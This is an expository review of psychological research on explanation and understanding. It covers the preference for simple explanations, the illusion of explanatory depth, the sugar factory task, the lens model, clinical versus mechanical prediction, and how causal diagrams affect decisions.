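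All of this depends on people's reports of their own thinking, which are hard to interpret. In the first experiment, people told to compare didn't report comparing more, perhaps because the robots were so alike that everybody compared them anyway. Explaining probably helps partly by prompting comparison, but we can't tell from the experiments how much of the benefit comes from it.

A good comparison can improve an explanation. Edwards and colleagues describe an experiment by Hoyos and Gentner, who asked six-year-olds why a model building with a diagonal brace was strong. Children who saw it next to a very similar building without a brace were more likely to mention the brace, and did better on a new problem, than children who saw the building alone or next to one that looked quite different.

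Comparison presumably helps people think of the right answer, which is different from judging an answer they already have. *Explanation Supports Hypothesis Generation in Learning*, a conference paper, separates these two steps in another category-learning task and reports that explaining helps people come up with hypotheses. This fits the robot results, since the foot rule is easy to check once someone has thought of it.

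### Choosing which questions to pursue

In these experiments the researchers decided what people should explain, but in everyday life people choose for themselves, and selectively. A baker whose loaf comes out flat will wonder why it didn't rise, but probably not why it weighs 812 grams. If people choose well, explaining could help them learn by directing their attention to questions worth answering.

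The psychologists Emily Liquin and Tania Lombrozo showed people "why" questions from internet forums, such as why food turns black when it burns. People were most curious when they expected the answer to teach them something new and to be useful later. These expectations could be wrong, so in another study Liquin, Callaway and Lombrozo used a mathematical model of learning to calculate how much information an answer was likely to provide. People were more curious when this amount was higher.

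Explaining can also improve the questions people ask next. Ruggeri, Xu and Lombrozo found that children who had explained what they observed in an unfamiliar domain later asked more informative questions and solved a problem about causes more efficiently. Here explaining did lead to new evidence, because it gave the children a better idea of what to ask and they got answers.

Curiosity seems to be a better guide than satisfaction. In other experiments by Liquin and Lombrozo, people were more satisfied with explanations they thought had taught them a lot, but their satisfaction was only weakly and inconsistently related to their scores on tests of learning. Such misplaced confidence is common. Dissatisfaction may be more useful because it keeps people looking, as it apparently did for those who were unhappy with the body rule.

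### The preference for simple explanations

Philosophers use the term "explanatory virtues" for the features that make an explanation seem good, and psychologists have mostly studied two of them, simplicity and breadth. Lombrozo's *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference* (2016) describes an early experiment in which people read about Cheryl, who had nausea, weight gain and fatigue. She might have been pregnant, or she might have had a stomach virus, stopped exercising and caught mononucleosis. People strongly preferred pregnancy as the explanation. When nausea was her only symptom, they preferred the virus.

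Probability alone could account for this. Suppose a patient has two symptoms, and one disease, which 5% of people have, would cause both. The only alternative is that the patient has two other diseases, each of which causes a different one of the symptoms and occurs in 10% of people. If those two diseases are independent, 1% of people (0.10 × 0.10) have both. The single disease is therefore five times as likely as the pair, even though it is half as common as either disease in the pair, so a doctor could diagnose it without preferring simple explanations.

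Lombrozo (2007) separated simplicity from probability in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* by asking people to diagnose aliens with two symptoms. People learned how common each disease was, then chose the most satisfying explanation. Most chose a single disease over an equally likely pair of diseases, and most didn't choose the pair until it was ten times likelier. In the example above, the single disease would have to be as rare as one in a thousand before most people chose the pair. Someone who preferred the single disease when the pair was five times likelier would be wrong five times out of six.

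People may find an explanation satisfying without thinking it the most likely, so their choices don't prove that they misjudged the odds. But those who chose a simple explanation when it was unlikely to be true also tended to overestimate how often its disease had occurred in the cases they had seen. They overestimated more when they chose the explanation before recalling the frequencies, which suggests that explaining distorted their memory. People can therefore learn something false by explaining, even when they saw accurate evidence a few minutes earlier.

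People don't always prefer the simpler explanation. When told how likely each explanation was, they chose the more likely one, even if it involved two diseases. In a version of the task with easier numbers and a clearer mechanism, children aged four to six preferred single causes, but adults did not. People seem to use simplicity to judge probability when the probability is hard to work out.

"Simple" can also mean several things. Suppose a patient is tired and losing weight. One explanation is that she has insomnia and a poor appetite. Another is that she has depression, which has caused both the insomnia and the poor appetite. The second explanation involves three causes rather than two, but leaves only one of them, the depression, unexplained. Lombrozo describes experiments she ran with Michael Pacer in which people preferred the explanation with fewer unexplained causes, even if it had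 more causes in total, and chose it more often than the probabilities justified.

People also don't always prefer explanations with fewer causes. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports an experiment in which 544 adults read one simple and one complex explanation. They strongly preferred one cause to two when there were two independent effects to explain, as in the alien experiment. The preference was modest when two causes had to act together to produce a single effect, and it reversed for a third arrangement of causes.

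Explaining can strengthen a preference for simplicity. Lombrozo describes a study in which young children saw two events that could have had one cause or two. Five-year-olds who explained the events were more likely than those who only reported them to reason as if there was a single cause. Four-year-olds answered at random whether or not they had explained. Six-year-olds favoured the single cause in both cases, perhaps because older children explain without prompting.

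Breadth is harder to separate from probability, because an explanation that covers more of the evidence usually has more evidence in its favour. Still, people sometimes misjudge breadth. Suppose one disease always causes abnormal blood levels of one substance, and another, equally common disease always causes abnormal levels of that substance and a second one. If a patient has an abnormal level of the first substance and no result yet for the second, the two diseases are equally likely. But people tend to choose the disease that affects only the first substance. They may be guessing that the missing result will be normal, as most results are, and then treating the guess as evidence.

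### Inference to the best explanation

In 1965, the philosopher Gilbert Harman used the term "inference to the best explanation" for believing an explanation because it is better than its rivals. A detective reasons this way when concluding that the butler did it because nothing else accounts for the clues as well. Such an inference can go wrong, because an explanation can be simple and broad but still false.

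Philosophers disagree about how this kind of inference relates to Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities. To apply it, we multiply the probability of each hypothesis before the evidence by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. The rule has no term for explanation, so if simplicity and breadth affect our conclusions, they must either do so through the probabilities we multiply or be an addition to the rule.

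Leah Henderson is among the philosophers who take the first view, that applying Bayes' rule properly favors good explanations. For example, suppose one hypothesis is that a coin is fair, and a more flexible one is that it has some fixed bias, with every possible bias equally likely. If ten tosses produce five heads, that result had a probability of about 25% under the fair-coin hypothesis but only 9% under the flexible one, which makes all eleven possible numbers of heads equally likely. The odds therefore shift toward the simpler hypothesis by a factor of about 2.7, without any added preference for simplicity. If the coin had landed heads nine times, the odds would have shifted toward the flexible hypothesis by a factor of about nine.

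Igor Douven defends the second view, that explanatory quality can justify a departure from Bayes' rule. Suppose a coin lands heads either 70% or 30% of the time, and we initially consider the two equally likely. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's initial probability of 0.5 by the probability of heads under that hypothesis. After one head, this gives 0.35 and 0.15, which are rescaled to add up to 1, so the hypothesis that the coin favours heads gets a probability of 0.70. A rival rule might add a bonus of 0.1 to whichever hypothesis explains the toss better before rescaling. The bonus raises 0.35 to 0.45, and rescaling then gives that hypothesis a probability of 0.75.

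The first toss points to the right coin 70% of the time, so the rival rule usually leaves us closer to the truth. But when the toss is misleading, the rival rule leaves us further away. If we measure inaccuracy by the squared distance from the truth, the average is 0.2125 for the rival rule and 0.21 for Bayes' rule. Which rule is better depends on whether we want to be close to the truth most of the time or to keep the average error low. Lombrozo reports that rules of this kind have beaten Bayes' rule in simulations where the goal was to be mostly right in the short term. Such a rule might suit a doctor who has to act today, although she would need to consider the harm an occasional large error could do.

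A bonus for the best explanation requires some way of measuring how good an explanation is. Lombrozo describes one measure of explanatory power, which compares how probable a hypothesis is when the event to be explained happens and when it doesn't:

(probability if it happens − probability if it doesn't) ÷ (probability if it happens + probability if it doesn't)

If the yeast was dead in 60% of flat loaves and 5% of risen ones, dead yeast scores (0.60 − 0.05) ÷ (0.60 + 0.05), or about 0.85. If it rained on 30% of the days when loaves stayed flat and on 30% of the days when they rose, rain scores zero. In a simple experiment, this measure matched people's judgements of explanations better than the alternatives did.

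Lombrozo also reports that models that include explanatory quality predict people's conclusions better than models that only calculate probabilities. This is evidence about how people reason, but it leaves open whether they should reason that way. She thinks both philosophical views may be partly right, depending on the virtue in question. But the coin examples don't justify the alien diagnoses. The disease frequencies already included any information that simplicity could add about the odds, and the single disease explained the symptoms no better than the pair did. If people wanted the correct diagnosis, neither view gives them a good reason to keep choosing the single disease until the pair was ten times more likely.

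## Why do people overestimate what they understand?

People overestimate what they understand partly because they mistake other things for understanding, such as knowing what a device is for, being able to see its parts, or hearing that experts have worked it out. Psychologists call the result the illusion of explanatory depth, the belief that one understands how something works in more detail than one does. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named it in 2002, and most later experiments use some version of their method.

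### Rating, explaining and rating again

Rozenblit and Keil first taught people to rate their understanding on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, people then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. Next they explained in writing how four of these worked, including how each step caused the next, and rated themselves again. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.

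People rated their understanding of a device lower after they tried to explain it. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, report that Rozenblit and Keil found no drop for procedures, such as cooking pasta, and a much smaller one for film plots and for facts, such as national capitals. So general overconfidence, or a habit of lowering one's ratings after any test, can't fully explain the drop. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, also found the drop for devices among second- and fourth-graders.

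A lower second rating doesn't prove that the first was too high, since people might feel discouraged after struggling to write. Testing what they know gives better evidence. In Britain, 81 people, most of whom rarely or never cycled, rated their knowledge of how bicycles work at 4.6 out of 7 on average. They then added the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame to an unfinished sketch. In 44% of the sketches, at least one mistake would have stopped the bicycle from working properly. The most common was a chain around both wheels, which would have to stretch whenever the rider steered. Poor drawing doesn't explain these mistakes, because 40% also made mistakes when they only had to choose between pictures.

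These people barely changed their ratings afterwards (4.5 on average). Perhaps writing an explanation makes people notice a step they can't fill in, whereas a drawing can look complete even when it's wrong.

Even when people lower their ratings, they may not be reacting to specific gaps in what they know. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports three experiments in which explaining how one thing works, such as a zipper, also lowered people's ratings of how well they understood unrelated things. Failing to explain a zipper teaches someone nothing about speedometers, but it may make them more cautious about claiming to understand anything.

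### What people mistake for understanding

Rozenblit and Keil proposed several causes. One is that people confuse what they can see in an object with what they know about it. Someone looking at a can opener can work out much of how it works by watching the wheel turn and the blade cut, so they rarely find out how little they could explain from memory. Rozenblit and Keil therefore predicted that people would overestimate their understanding more for devices with visible parts than for those with hidden ones.

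People also find it harder to judge whether they can explain something than whether they know a fact or a procedure. An explanation of how a zipper works has no obvious end, because each part raises further questions, whereas someone asked for the capital of Hungary either produces a name or doesn't. Few people ever have to explain a zipper, so they don't get the regular test that a cook gets every time she makes pasta. Rozenblit and Keil thought that both differences contribute to the illusion.

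Another possible cause is that people confuse what a device does with how it does it, because everyday English uses the same words to ask about both. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks, "How does this work?" They want to know which button to press and would be annoyed by a lecture on radio waves.

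Silk-Eglit and Kurtz suspected that this ambiguity had affected the original experiments. If people first rate how well they know what a zipper does, and later rate how well they explained its mechanism, the second rating will be lower even if both are accurate. They gave 83 undergraduates a list of 15 objects. Some rated their general understanding of each object, as in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments, and others rated how well they understood the way it physically worked. Everyone then explained a zipper and a hand-operated air pump.

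Asking about physical workings reduced the drop by 0.60 standard deviations. The calculation seems to treat each student's two ratings as if they came from different students, which would make the result look more certain than it is, but the reduction also appeared for each device separately. The illusion disappeared for the pump, while some of it remained for the zipper. So part of the illusion comes from misunderstanding the experimenter's question. That misunderstanding could still matter outside the laboratory, because people who confuse the two questions there will also overestimate what they know about mechanisms.

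Silk-Eglit and Kurtz also found that students who compared the devices with similar ones before explaining them lowered their ratings of their own understanding more than students who did not. They had expected a smaller drop, because they thought the comparison would help students explain the devices better.

Education only partly protects people from overestimating what they understand. *The Curse of Expertise* (2016) found that people with more education judged their understanding of familiar topics accurately but overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own college major. They had forgotten much of the detail without noticing. A graduate who once passed an exam on enzymes may correctly remember that she understood them and assume that she still does.

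### Borrowing other people's understanding

People understand only a fraction of what they rely on. *Folkscience* (Keil, 2003) argues that people have only skeletal expectations about how things work, and supplement them by judging and relying on what others know. This is sensible, but it may make it hard to keep track of who knows what.

*Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (Sloman and Rabb, 2016) tested this with invented discoveries, such as a new kind of glowing rock and a weather system with helium rain. Inventing the discoveries let the researchers vary what scientists were said to know without giving participants any explanation. In all four experiments, people rated their own understanding higher when they read that scientists understood the phenomenon than when they read that scientists did not.

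Sloman's university, Brown (2016), describes the effect as small but consistent, and notes that most people gave low ratings in every condition. The first experiment had 69 participants. Fullerton, Sloman and Chan later found the same effect in China (*Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*).

People seem to have counted knowledge as partly their own if they could have got hold of it, because the effect vanished when the scientists had an explanation but kept it secret. If people had simply taken the scientists' success as a sign that the phenomenon was easy to understand, a secret explanation should have worked just as well. The illusion also tends to be weaker for mental disorders, which experts understand poorly, than for devices. This is what we would expect if people feel more confident about a subject when experts understand it.

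*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they already know what they could easily find with a search engine or an AI. People who carry a phone may therefore overestimate what they could explain without it.

### Explaining political policies

If people hold strong political views because they overestimate their understanding of policies, asking them to explain a policy might make them more moderate. Fernbach, Rogers, Fox and Sloman tested this in 2013, using the rate, explain and rate again procedure. The policies included a national flat tax, a cap-and-trade system and unilateral sanctions on Iran, according to Sloman's *Ignorance and the Community of Knowledge*.

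After trying to explain in detail how a policy would work, people rated their understanding of it lower and took more moderate positions. Listing reasons for their opinion had neither effect, according to the abstract Kling quotes in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*. This difference is plausible, since someone can support a flat tax because "it's fair" without knowing how it would work. Explaining also made people less willing to donate to political groups.

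Later studies have not reproduced the change in political positions. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated two of the experiments in three samples of 306, 405 and 343 people. Participants again reported understanding the policies less after explaining them, but none of the key effects on moderation was statistically significant. FORRT's online replication record, *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, lists this attempt as a failure, along with one by Walker and colleagues (2023), who found that people took more extreme positions when they put their understanding of a policy into words.

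There is now little reason to expect that explaining a policy will moderate anyone's views. The original team found this effect in three experiments, but the later samples were larger. American politics may also have changed since 2012, which could explain the different results.

The fall in rated understanding is much more dependable. *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* reproduced it with a much larger sample than earlier studies. The researchers had hoped that discovering how little they understood would make people more open to an argument about the policy, but found that it can make them harder to persuade. People can evidently admit that they don't know how a policy works and still support it. Many may have held their opinion for other reasons, such as party loyalty or a sense of fairness.

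### The appeal of irrelevant detail

People overestimate what they already know, and they can also feel they have understood something after reading an explanation that contains nothing useful.

*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* describes how Weisberg and colleagues (2008) showed people descriptions of psychological phenomena, each with an explanation. Good explanations gave a reason for the phenomenon, while bad ones just restated it. Both kinds appeared with and without a piece of neuroscience that added nothing to the explanation. An invented example of a bad explanation is "people forget names because names are hard to remember." Adding that scans show activity in the brain's memory circuits when people try to recall a name doesn't improve it.

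In the first experiment, the 81 people without training in neuroscience found the explanations more satisfying when they included neuroscience. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* notes that the effect occurs in people without advanced training.

Scurich and Shniderman (2014) wrote in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* that most attempts to replicate this result, and a related finding about brain images, had failed. In their own experiments, people judged a neuroscience study sound when its conclusion matched what they already believed, and found fault with the same study when it didn't, which suggests that neuroscience has no special power to persuade.

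*Idea Technology and Ideology* reports that in a follow-up by Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, irrelevant neuroscience again raised people's ratings of explanations, especially bad ones. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) found that people also rated explanations in other sciences more highly if they included irrelevant detail from a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of something biological. The mixed results suggest that the effect is real but modest, and that it depends on the materials and on what the reader already believes.

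Readers may be applying a reasonable rule too widely. In science, lower-level details often explain higher-level phenomena, as the behavior of molecules explains why a gas expands when heated. Readers who can't tell whether a particular detail explains anything may take its presence as a sign of a good explanation.

Things other than neuroscience can also make an explanation feel better than it is. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists experiments in which people preferred longer explanations, explanations with more causes, and explanations that gave the phenomenon an empty label. The preference for more causes seems to contradict the alien diagnoses, where most people chose one disease over two. But either preference can make people favour an explanation for reasons other than its truth.

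### Is the feeling of understanding evidence of anything?

The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that the feeling of understanding something is no evidence of understanding it. He pointed to two well-known biases that can produce the feeling, overconfidence and hindsight. Hindsight makes an outcome seem obvious once we know it, so almost any story leading up to it sounds right. Both biases work equally well on true and false explanations. Trout concluded that the quality of an explanation depends on how accurately it describes the world, not on how satisfying people find it.

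*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) uses the experiments by Keil and his colleagues to argue that scientists may also overestimate how deeply they understand their subjects. Scientists have more ways than other people of finding out that they are wrong, such as experiments and hostile reviewers, which work regardless of how convinced the researcher feels.

"No evidence" is a stronger claim than "poor evidence", however. By Bayes' rule, the feeling of understanding is evidence that an explanation is true if it accompanies true explanations more often than false ones. Suppose people feel they understand 80% of the true explanations they read and 60% of the false ones. If an explanation is as likely to be true as false, the feeling raises the probability that it is true only slightly, from 50% to about 57%. The feeling would be no evidence only if the two percentages were equal.

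One could still reply, drawing on Liquin and Lombrozo (2022), that satisfaction with an explanation tracks useful learning imperfectly but better than chance. They found a weak link between satisfaction and test scores, which gives this reply only limited support. The link also concerns learning rather than truth, since someone can learn a false explanation thoroughly, find it satisfying and do well on a test on it.

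The neuroscience experiments test more directly whether people can judge the quality of an explanation. *Idea Technology and Ideology* reports that people choosing between a good and a bad explanation usually picked the good one. They had trouble when only the bad one mentioned the brain. Their judgement was therefore somewhat reliable, but someone who knew this weakness could exploit it. The task was also relatively easy, because the bad explanations were circular. Circularity is easier to spot than falsehood, and how satisfying an explanation feels is probably a worse guide to whether it is false.

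The bicycle drawings give a rough estimate of how well people judge their own understanding. Those who rated their knowledge higher made fewer errors, with a correlation of 0.43 in the first group, 0.36 in a second group of non-experts and 0.35 among keen cyclists. (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.) Differences in the ratings thus accounted for less than a fifth of the differences in errors. The feeling of understanding is therefore well short of reliable, but these results are hard to reconcile with the claim that it carries no information. Trout's view is easier to defend if he means that nobody should accept an explanation because it feels right.

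Attempting the task did not consistently make people better at judging themselves. The correlation rose slightly in the first group, to 0.48, but fell to 0.32 and 0.29 in the other two. No one had told the participants whether their bicycle drawings were right.

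## Do understanding and accurate judgement come apart in people?

Understanding and accurate judgement don't always go together in people. People can learn to run a system whose workings they can't describe, and experts who can explain their cases often predict less accurately than a simple formula. But in most of the well-known examples, the gap between understanding and judgement is smaller than it first appears, because the tests miss some of what people know or leave it unclear whether they understood anything.

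### Running a sugar factory

The best-known example of accuracy without understanding comes from *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (Berry and Broadbent, 1984). Participants managed a simulated sugar factory, trying to bring output to 9,000 tons and keep it there. Each month they chose how many workers to employ and then saw how much sugar the factory had produced.

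Nobody told the managers the rule that determined output. Each month's output, in thousands of tons, was twice the number of workers, in hundreds, minus the previous month's output, give or take 1 at random. If the factory made 6,000 tons last month and the manager employs 700 workers, output will be 2 × 7 − 6 = 8, or 8,000 tons, ignoring the random variation. If she keeps 700 workers the next month, output will be 2 × 7 − 8 = 6, or 6,000 tons again. The rule is hard to spot because the same decision has different results in successive months.

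Practice made people better at controlling the system but no better at answering written questions about it. People who received an explanation of the system answered more questions correctly, but they controlled it better only if they also had to talk through their decisions as they worked. Talking through decisions without the explanation made no difference.

Berry and Broadbent even found that better controllers tended to answer fewer questions correctly. Many psychologists took this as a sign that people have two separate ways of learning, only one of which produces knowledge they can put into words. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative correlations between control performance and verbalizable knowledge*, offered a simpler explanation. A manager who reaches 9,000 tons and stays there sees much the same month repeatedly, while one who keeps missing the target sees the factory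 in many different states. If a question asks what 500 workers would produce after a month of 4,000 tons, the poor manager may remember a similar month (the answer is 6,000), but the good manager may never have seen one. In two experiments, better controllers had seen fewer combinations of workforce and output, and people who had seen more combinations answered more questions correctly, although both effects depended on the conditions.

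The questions may also miss things that good managers could say. "Once you're at 9,000, keep 900 workers and ignore small swings" is true and useful, but it doesn't answer a question about a month of 4,000 tons. In 1989, Stanley, Mathews and colleagues asked people who had practised the task to give instructions to somebody else. Newcomers given the instructions did better than those without them, so the practised managers could state some of what they knew. But their own control had improved well before their instructions became useful. *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?* (1997) discusses how hard it is to establish whether someone's knowledge can be put into words.

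The sugar factory task shows that people can control a system well without explanatory understanding of it. A manager who runs the factory well but can't say what would happen from an unfamiliar starting point is like the pupil who memorised the table of falling times. The task doesn't show that good managers can't put any of their knowledge into words, and it is weak evidence that there are two separate kinds of learning.

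### Learning from outcomes alone

The sugar factory followed a fairly strict rule, but most of what people try to predict is less orderly. A woman who runs an ice-cream kiosk, for example, might predict each day's sales from the temperature, the wind and whether the schools are open. Psychologists call these pieces of information cues. In the laboratory version, participants see the values of a few cues, make a prediction and then find out the correct answer, often for a hundred rounds or more. People learn slowly from this outcome feedback.

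One reason is that a single outcome reflects both the cues and chance. If the kiosk owner predicts 200 sales and makes 150, she may have given the temperature too much weight, or a coach party may have cancelled. Berndt Brehmer argued in 1980 that people make the problem worse by assuming that some rule must work every time, so when chance makes a good rule fail, they drop it and look for another. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the people who explained vehicles had similar trouble with a rule that had exceptions.

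Chance is only part of the problem, though. Adelman (1981) compared outcome feedback with cognitive feedback, which tells people how cues, judgements and outcomes are related. When the subject matter gave no hint of how the cues related to the outcome, people did better with cognitive feedback, even when the cues predicted the outcome perfectly.

Cognitive feedback can include several things. Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues, in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, tested three components that Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor had distinguished in a 1989 review. For the kiosk owner they would look like this:

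| Component | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task information | How the cues relate to the outcome | "Temperature matters twice as much as wind" |
| Cognitive information | How the person uses the cues | "Your forecasts depend mostly on the wind" |
| Functional validity information | How the person's judgements relate to the outcome | "Your forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with sales" |

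The 1989 review suggested that task information was the useful component. Balzer, Hammer and colleagues report in *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance* that the later experiment confirmed cognitive feedback doesn't work without task information. In *Determinants of linear judgment*, a meta-analysis of about five decades of research, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) similarly found that task information was the most effective feedback in the learning studies they examined.

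In these experiments, people judge more accurately after learning how the cues relate to the outcome. But this knowledge is shallow, since the kiosk owner could use the fact that temperature matters twice as much as wind without knowing why. This knowledge is also easy to turn into a forecast, which may be why task information helps here while instruction alone didn't help people run the sugar factory. A factory manager who knows the rule still has to work backwards each month from the target to the right number of workers.

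### Separating knowledge from consistency

If the kiosk owner's forecasts are poor, she may have the wrong idea of what drives sales. She may also have the right idea and apply it unevenly, or sales may simply be hard to predict. The lens model equation, which Ledyard Tucker published in 1964, separates these possibilities. Its simple form is:

accuracy = *G* × *Rs* × *Re*

Accuracy here is the correlation between a person's judgements and the outcomes. *G* is how well the person's use of the cues matches the true relations between the cues and the outcomes. *Rs* is consistency, or how closely the judgements follow a fixed weighting of the cues. *Re* is predictability, or how closely the outcomes follow the best fixed weighting of the cues.

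Suppose the kiosk owner has a *G* of 0.9 and an *Rs* of 0.7, and that *Re* is 0.8. Her accuracy is only 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.50, although she weighs the cues almost correctly. If she applied the same knowledge with perfect consistency, her accuracy would rise to 0.9 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.72, an improvement of more than 40% without learning anything new about ice cream. A rival with a *G* of 0.7 and an *Rs* of 0.9 would also score about 0.50, despite knowing less. Nobody using a fixed weighting of these cues could score above 0.8, because *Re* limits how well such a weighting can predict sales.

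The fuller equation has an extra term:

accuracy = (*G* × *Rs* × *Re*) + *C* × √(1 − *Rs*²) × √(1 − *Re*²)

*C* is the correlation between the parts of the judgements and the outcomes that the fixed weightings don't account for. If the owner raises her forecast because there is a regatta in the bay, and sales do go up, departing from her usual weights improved her forecast. A *C* of 0.2 would add 0.2 × 0.71 × 0.6, or about 0.09, and bring her accuracy to 0.59. The term containing *C* is zero if *C* is zero, meaning that her departures are unrelated to what the formula misses in the outcomes, or if *Rs* or *Re* is 1, because the weightings then account for all of the variation in the judgements or the outcomes. Researchers can leave the term out when any of these conditions is approximately true.

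The equation also shows when a formula should replace the person it imitates. A formula that consistently applied the owner's average weights would score 0.72. To beat it, she would need a *C* slightly above 0.5, so that her well-judged exceptions made up for the roughly 0.22 she loses through inconsistency. Psychologists use the term "bootstrapping" for replacing a person with such a formula. How often this improves accuracy is less certain, because *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* argues that earlier meta-analyses did not correct properly for problems such as measurement error, which may have biased their estimates.

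Karelaia and Hogarth found that people's accuracy was fairly high on average and that they could use cues about as well in noisy environments as in predictable ones. Judging people only by their accuracy would therefore underrate those who work in unpredictable fields. But *G* doesn't measure explanatory understanding. Someone can learn nearly perfect weights through habit, or copy them from a colleague, without being able to say what would happen if the kiosk moved inland.

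### Experts against formulas

Doctors, psychologists and parole officers often have to predict what will happen to a particular person, and can usually give reasons for their predictions. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, distinguish two ways of combining the information about a case. In the clinical method, an expert considers the information informally, perhaps with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation produces the prediction. An equation to predict whether a patient will return to hospital might just add up points for earlier admissions, age and living alone.

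In a 1954 book, Paul Meehl compared experts' predictions with mechanical ones. He found about twenty studies, and in nearly all of them the mechanical method did at least as well as the experts. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, made the same comparison across studies of human health and behavior. Mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the remaining studies, about half of the total, the two methods were similarly accurate.

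The lens model may help explain how an expert who understands her cases could still predict less accurately than a formula. She may weigh the evidence well on average but give the same facts different weights at different times, while a formula always weighs them the same way. She can also notice facts that the formula leaves out, but that only helps if she knows when to act on them. Meehl's example was a man whose habits give him a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but who has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. But experts who treat too many cases as exceptions like this one will overrule the formula when it is right.

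So being good at explaining cases doesn't guarantee accurate predictions, even in the expert's own field. These studies tested only the experts' predictions, so they don't show whether the experts understood their cases. Research on the illusion of explanatory depth shows that people can give a fluent explanation, and believe it, without understanding much. Besides making predictions, a psychiatrist has to decide what to do for a patient, and a formula built from past admissions may not show whether a new drug or a visiting nurse would change the result. People with some knowledge of the field also usually choose what goes into the formula.

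### Causal information that makes decisions worse

*How causal information affects decisions* (Zheng, Marsh and colleagues, 2020) found that telling people what causes what in a problem can make their decisions worse. The researchers asked 1,718 people to advise Jane, a new student who wanted to avoid gaining weight at college without giving up her social life. The options were a 30-minute walk every weekend, a healthy diet, avoiding friends and watching less television. The researchers counted the healthy diet as correct because it had the most direct effect on weight.

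Of the people who saw only the question, 88.8% chose the diet. Others also saw a correct account of what affects weight, either as text or as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The diet was chosen by 82.7% of those who read the text and 80.1% of those who saw the diagram. Most of the difference seems to have gone to the weekend walk, which 14.5% of each of these groups chose, compared with 9.1% of those who saw only the question. This is probably because the diagram listed physical activity as a cause of healthy weight. People had to notice for themselves that one short walk a week was less than the recommended amount.

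A question about type 2 diabetes gave the opposite result. Among people who didn't have the disease, 69.9% gave the best answer without a diagram and 86.6% with one. When Zheng and colleagues repeated both experiments, the diagram made people less confident about weight and more confident about diabetes. They suspected that people struggle to combine new causal information with their existing beliefs, and struggle less when they have few beliefs about the subject. People also did well with invented devices, about which they could have no existing beliefs. When a diagram showed which switches sped up a conveyor belt, 92% chose correctly.

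Later results make familiarity a less convincing explanation. In *Tell me something I don't know*, a 2020 conference paper, Kleinberg and Marsh asked five new questions about diabetes. This time the diagrams made people without the disease less accurate. The table shows the main comparisons.

| Study | Topic | Correct without causal information | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, experiment 1 | Weight | 88.8% | 80.1% |
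| Zheng and colleagues, experiment 3 | Weight | 89.1% | 77.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues, experiment 4 | Retirement savings | 70.3% | 58.0% |
| Zheng and colleagues, experiment 2 | Diabetes (people without it) | 69.9% | 86.6% |
| Zheng and colleagues, experiment 3 | Diabetes (people without it) | 66.9% | 86.6% |
| Zheng and colleagues, experiment 4 | Diabetes (people without it) | 68.9% | 66.1% |
| Kleinberg and Marsh, experiment 1 | Diabetes (people without it) | 74.8% | 60.1% |
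| Kleinberg and Marsh, experiment 2 | Diabetes (people without it) | 72.1% | 58.6% |

(The figures for experiment 4 combine text and diagrams. The others are for diagrams.)

Causal information seems to consistently harm decisions about weight and savings, but causal information about diabetes helped in two experiments, made no clear difference in one and did harm in two. There is also little evidence on people who have diabetes. In Zheng and colleagues' second experiment, the accuracy of participants with diabetes fell from 61.5% to 50.0%, but the groups had only 13 and ten people, so the fall could easily be due to chance.

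The 2020 conference paper also tested a remedy. Some people without diabetes first tried to explain how the disease develops and how treatment controls it, which led them to lower their ratings of their own understanding. Afterwards they did about equally well with a diagram (70.6%) and without one (71.2%). A true-or-false quiz on diabetes had the same effect, whether or not people saw their scores. Discovering the limits of their knowledge seems to have kept the diagram from harming people's performance, but the diagram still didn't improve it.

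### Too much information, or too little guidance

The diagrams that did harm contained more than people needed, so Kleinberg and Marsh (2023), in *Less is more*, tried smaller diagrams that showed only the causes relevant to a particular decision. On questions about weight, people averaged 84% correct with these, and 68% with either no diagram or the full diagram that the smaller ones were taken from. The smaller diagrams also helped across 12 other topics, from buying a house to lowering income tax.

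Adding just two more factors to the diagrams removed most of their benefit. In one experiment, people averaged 75% with the small diagrams, 63% with the larger ones and 54% with none, and the larger diagrams were not reliably better than having no diagram. But when the researchers coloured the relevant part of a large diagram orange, accuracy rose to 81%, compared with 66% with no diagram. A highlighted diagram contains as much information as a plain one and should be as hard to reconcile with existing beliefs. Kleinberg and Marsh conclude that people mainly struggle to work out which part of a causal account matters for the decision.

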